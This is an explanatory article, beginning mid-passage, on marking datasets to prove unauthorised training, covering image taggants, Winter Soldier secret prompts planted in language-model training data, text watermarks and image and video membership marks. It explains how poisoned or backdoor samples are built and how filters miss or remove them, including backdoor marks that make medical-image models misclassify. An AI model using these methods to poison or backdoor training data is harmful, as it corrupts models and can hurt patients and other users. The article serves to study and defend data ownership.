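5. Later, the owner sends the key pictures to a suspect model and counts how often the key's label is among its top ten predictions.

If a key pairs a square of noise with the label "goldfish", the owner changes some goldfish pictures. The changes are meant to make training on those pictures affect the model in the same way as training on the key would. The owner therefore looks for changes that maximise

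cos(∇*L*(key), Σ ∇*L*(changed pictures)),

where each gradient ∇*L* describes how a picture pushes the model's parameters during training. The key itself never appears in the published data, and every published label is correct.

Bouaziz and colleagues changed 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,280 pictures, and trained four models on the result. On average, the models ranked the right label in their top ten for 87.5% of the ten keys. With 1,000 classes, a model trained without the marks would do so for 1% by chance. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 64.2% with or without the marks. Changing only 0.01% of the pictures was not enough, because the models then got just 5% of the keys right.

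The reported *p*-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ combines all four models. An owner with one suspect model that got nine of the ten keys right would have a *p*-value of about 10⁻¹⁷, which is still overwhelming evidence. The researchers generated 20 keys and kept the ten that seemed easiest to plant, which might favour labels that models tend to give to noise anyway. Even if this selection kept every key that matched by chance, the probability of nine hits would be only about 10⁻¹³.

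The mark was much weaker when the trainer's methods differed from the owner's. With different random changes to the pictures during training, the score fell from 87.5% to 32.5%. When the trainer also used a different family of network, the score fell to between 7.5% and 12.5%, or about one key in ten. A model that was not trained on the marked data has almost a 10% chance of getting one key in ten right. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test a trainer who used only part of the dataset or mixed it with other data, although both seem likely in practice.

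### Winter Soldier

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to language models. Each secret is a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one, five or ten random tokens. For each secret, the owner creates 64 short texts that push a model's parameters in the same direction as the secret would.

Words can't be changed slightly the way pixels can, so the owner adjusts the probability of every possible token at each position in a text, then samples tokens from those probabilities. The owner adds repeated copies of these texts to the dataset, but not the secret itself, so the response should still appear even if the trainer stops the model from repeating its training data word for word.

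Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on data in which planted texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. For the largest model, four secrets with five-token responses gave a *p*-value of 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵, about what 17 hits out of the 20 response tokens would give. A membership test on the same model, using 1,000 ordinary training samples, gave weaker evidence (*p* = 0.025) and needed the model's full probabilities. The planted texts had no significant effect on standard benchmark scores.

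As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the amount of poison seemed to matter more than its share of the training data. The mark worked about equally well at 0.003% of 5 billion tokens and 0.00075% of 20 billion, and the researchers estimated that around 120,000 tokens were needed. However, some secrets may be much easier to plant than others. In this experiment, only 20–25% of the response tokens were among the 360-million-parameter model's top 20 predictions, compared with 80% in another experiment with the same share of poison.

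Further training on a billion clean tokens did not weaken the mark at any model size. Those tokens were the same kind of text as the original training data, so the result provides little evidence about whether the mark would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

The method is also expensive, because owners have to train a language model before they can create the texts. In an earlier version of the paper, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) warned that some owners may be unable to afford this.

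### How unlikely is a lucky match?

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the service shows its 20 most likely predictions for each position. If the owner drew a secret token at random, the chance that it is among those 20 is

*p* = 20 / 50,000 = 0.0004.

This holds however the model behaves, because the model's 20 choices cover the same fraction of the vocabulary whichever tokens they are. For a response of *n* tokens, the probability of at least *h* hits is

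P = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summing over *j* from *h* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* positions out of *n*. For five hits in ten, nearly all of the sum comes from the first term, 252 × 0.0004⁵ × 0.9996⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

| Hits in ten tokens | Probability of at least this many by luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

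The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The draw was random.** The owner must have chosen each token independently, with equal probability, from the suspect model's own vocabulary. When Bouaziz and colleagues tested a model that splits text into different tokens, 59% of the response tokens were still in its top 20, but the calculation no longer applied exactly.
- **The owner chose the secret first.** Anyone can query a finished model, note its answers and call them a secret. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026), a paper on marking models, recommends timestamping a cryptographic hash of the secret key with a public ledger or trusted authority before release.
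- **The secret did not leak.** A trainer might pick it up from somewhere else, including the owner's own test queries if the service trains on what its users type.
- **The owner reports every attempt.** Someone who tries 1,000 secrets on an innocent model should expect about four of them to score at least one hit. Five hits would remain extremely unlikely.

With *p*-values this small, a programming error or a leaked secret is a far more likely explanation than chance, so an expert witness would do better to document the procedure than to seek an even smaller *p*-value.

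The test also detects only the planted texts, not the rest of the owner's data. In one experiment, Bouaziz and colleagues put the planted texts into a completely different dataset, and the mark was just as strong. They present this as evidence of robustness, but it also means that if somebody copied those texts to another website, the test could flag a trainer who had not used the owner's dataset.

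### Marks for text that people will read

The planted texts in *Winter Soldier* are nonsense, which makes them unsuitable for a newspaper article. *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases instead. A language model rewrites each document in ten ways, and a second model scores how predictable each version is. The owner publishes a version that scores close to the original. If the published version is unusually predictable to a suspect model compared with the unpublished original, that suggests the model trained on the published version.

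Their method detected marked text that made up less than 0.001% of the training corpus, but it needs the suspect model's token probabilities. Its *p*-values are also less secure, because they depend on the assumption that two models that have not seen the text would rate the two versions in similar proportion. The calculation for *Winter Soldier* requires no assumption about how such a model behaves.

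Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make small edits to text so that randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often. The owner then looks for those pairs in text the model generates, so the test does not need the model's probabilities. It gave *p*-values below 0.01 for fine-tuned models, even when marked text was less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. That is a much larger share than the other two methods require.

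*RaMark* (2026) gives synthetic tables a mark designed to survive when someone trains a new model on them. Its tests simulated a service with 100,000 data owners, each with a different mark. At that scale, a *p*-value threshold of 0.01 would be useless, because an unmarked table would match about 1,000 owners by chance.

### Images, video and ordinary users' photographs

Many marking methods make certain records easier for a model to memorise, then measure how well a suspect model has memorised them, without relying on a secret answer. These marks are usually simpler to test for, but researchers have to estimate the false positive rates by experiment.

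HoneyImage, by Zhu, Han and Yang (2025), starts with pictures that are hard for a model to classify, because training on such a picture greatly changes the model's loss on it. The owner finds them by splitting the data in half, training a model on each half, and testing it on the other. The owner then makes small changes to the hardest pictures, which increase the difference in loss between models trained with and without them.

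*VICTOR* adds faint, smoothly varying noise to every frame of selected video clips. The owner publishes the altered versions of some clips and the original versions of others, keeping the other version of each private. A model trained on the published dataset should respond differently to the two groups.

MembershipTracker, an earlier method by Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), is for people who can't train a model of their own. A user blends random coloured stripes and a little noise into some photographs before posting them. The user can then test a suspect model by comparing its average loss on those photographs with its average loss on others with different random stripes. Using the same photographs with different stripes would make the comparison cleaner, because only the random pattern would differ.

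| | HoneyImage | VICTOR | MembershipTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Labelled images | Video clips | Users' photographs |
| Share altered | 1% of each test collection, about 3% of the owner's part | 1% of clips | Usually 0.1% of the training set per user |
| Access needed | Class probabilities | Class probabilities, or the top five labels | Class probabilities; labels alone also worked |
| False positives | 13% and 17.5% on two medical datasets | None in 100 comparisons per setting | 0% while catching every user whose photographs the trainer used |
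| After fine-tuning | Not covered in the main experiments | Caught 80–100% of guilty models, with no false positives | 0.5% for one user in one test; 21.4% with 25 users |

HoneyImage's error rates are for single pictures, and a verdict based on a hundred pictures could be more accurate. The method also worked when the owner and trainer used different types of network. On skin images, the AUROC was 0.887 when both used the same type and at least 0.964 with three other types.

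VICTOR's 100 comparisons involved only ten innocent models, each tested against ten versions of the dataset. Across two datasets and three types of network, the tests covered 60 innocent models and produced no false accusations. The actual false positive rate is therefore probably below about 5%, but a data owner could not claim in court that it is zero. The mark reduced models' accuracy by between 1.1 and 4.2 percentage points. Stopping training early or removing parts of the network made the mark harder to detect on the smaller dataset, but also reduced accuracy there by at least 16 points.

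MembershipTracker works well for one person but lowers the model's accuracy when many people use it. On a collection of small images, accuracy fell by 1.39 points with 100 users and by 8.93 with 500. The stripes are also visible on close inspection. The method does not transfer easily to video. In the VICTOR paper's tests, a video version wrongly flagged models that had not been trained on the marked videos in up to 52% of cases.

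### When safety filters remove owners' marks

A filter for poisoned samples may also flag records that an owner has marked, because it can't identify why someone altered a record. A responsible trainer has good reason to discard the altered record either way.

The marks in *Winter Soldier* would probably not survive ordinary data cleaning, because a standard quality classifier rated every planted text as low quality. A trainer could remove the marks without looking for them, then train on the rest of the dataset without being detected by the owner's test. A negative result is therefore no evidence that the trainer avoided using the data.

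Data taggants were much harder to find. Three poison detectors flagged 6.9%, 48.7% and 12.7% of the marked pictures, compared with 7.7%, 51.2% and 10.8% of all pictures, so they did no better than chance overall. This is good for owners but worrying for trainers. Taggants are made with a technique from research on poisoning with correct labels, so an attacker's samples made in the same way might pass the same detectors. The tests predate Telltale and SCR, which might do better. However, any filter that catches more attacks of this kind is also likely to remove more owners' marks.

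Some marks can harm people who have no part in the dispute. A common method is to plant a backdoor and then check whether its trigger works. *X-Mark* (2026), for example, checks whether medical-image models misclassify marked images. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that backdoor marks often need wrong labels, which can make models less accurate and may be detectable as anomalies. When Zhu and colleagues tested three backdoor marks on skin images, the models classified only 1–2% of the marked images correctly, compared with 98.8% of HoneyImages.

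The backdoor can harm patients whose scans the model misreads, even though an owner might argue that a trainer who takes data without permission accepts this risk. A hospital that paid for a licence gets the same backdoor as a company that copied the files, and anyone who discovers the trigger can use it. Taggants and secret prompts are safer because they affect the model's response to random noise or meaningless text, which ordinary users have no reason to send.

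Owners who license their data can at least tell customers that it contains marks and how much the marks reduce accuracy, without revealing the keys. This disclosure would not help a customer distinguish the owner's marks from an attacker's poison in the same files. A customer who filters the data for poison would still have to choose between keeping suspicious records and discarding data they had paid for.

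Some owners want to prevent unauthorised use rather than prove it. They alter their pictures so that a model trained on them performs badly on normal ones. This would also ruin a dataset for licensed users, so it makes more sense for personal photographs that nobody is supposed to train on. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) adds a detectable mark to data altered in this way. In its tests, some defences weakened the mark and completely removed the protection. A trainer could then use the pictures, and the owner would have less evidence of how the trainer got them.
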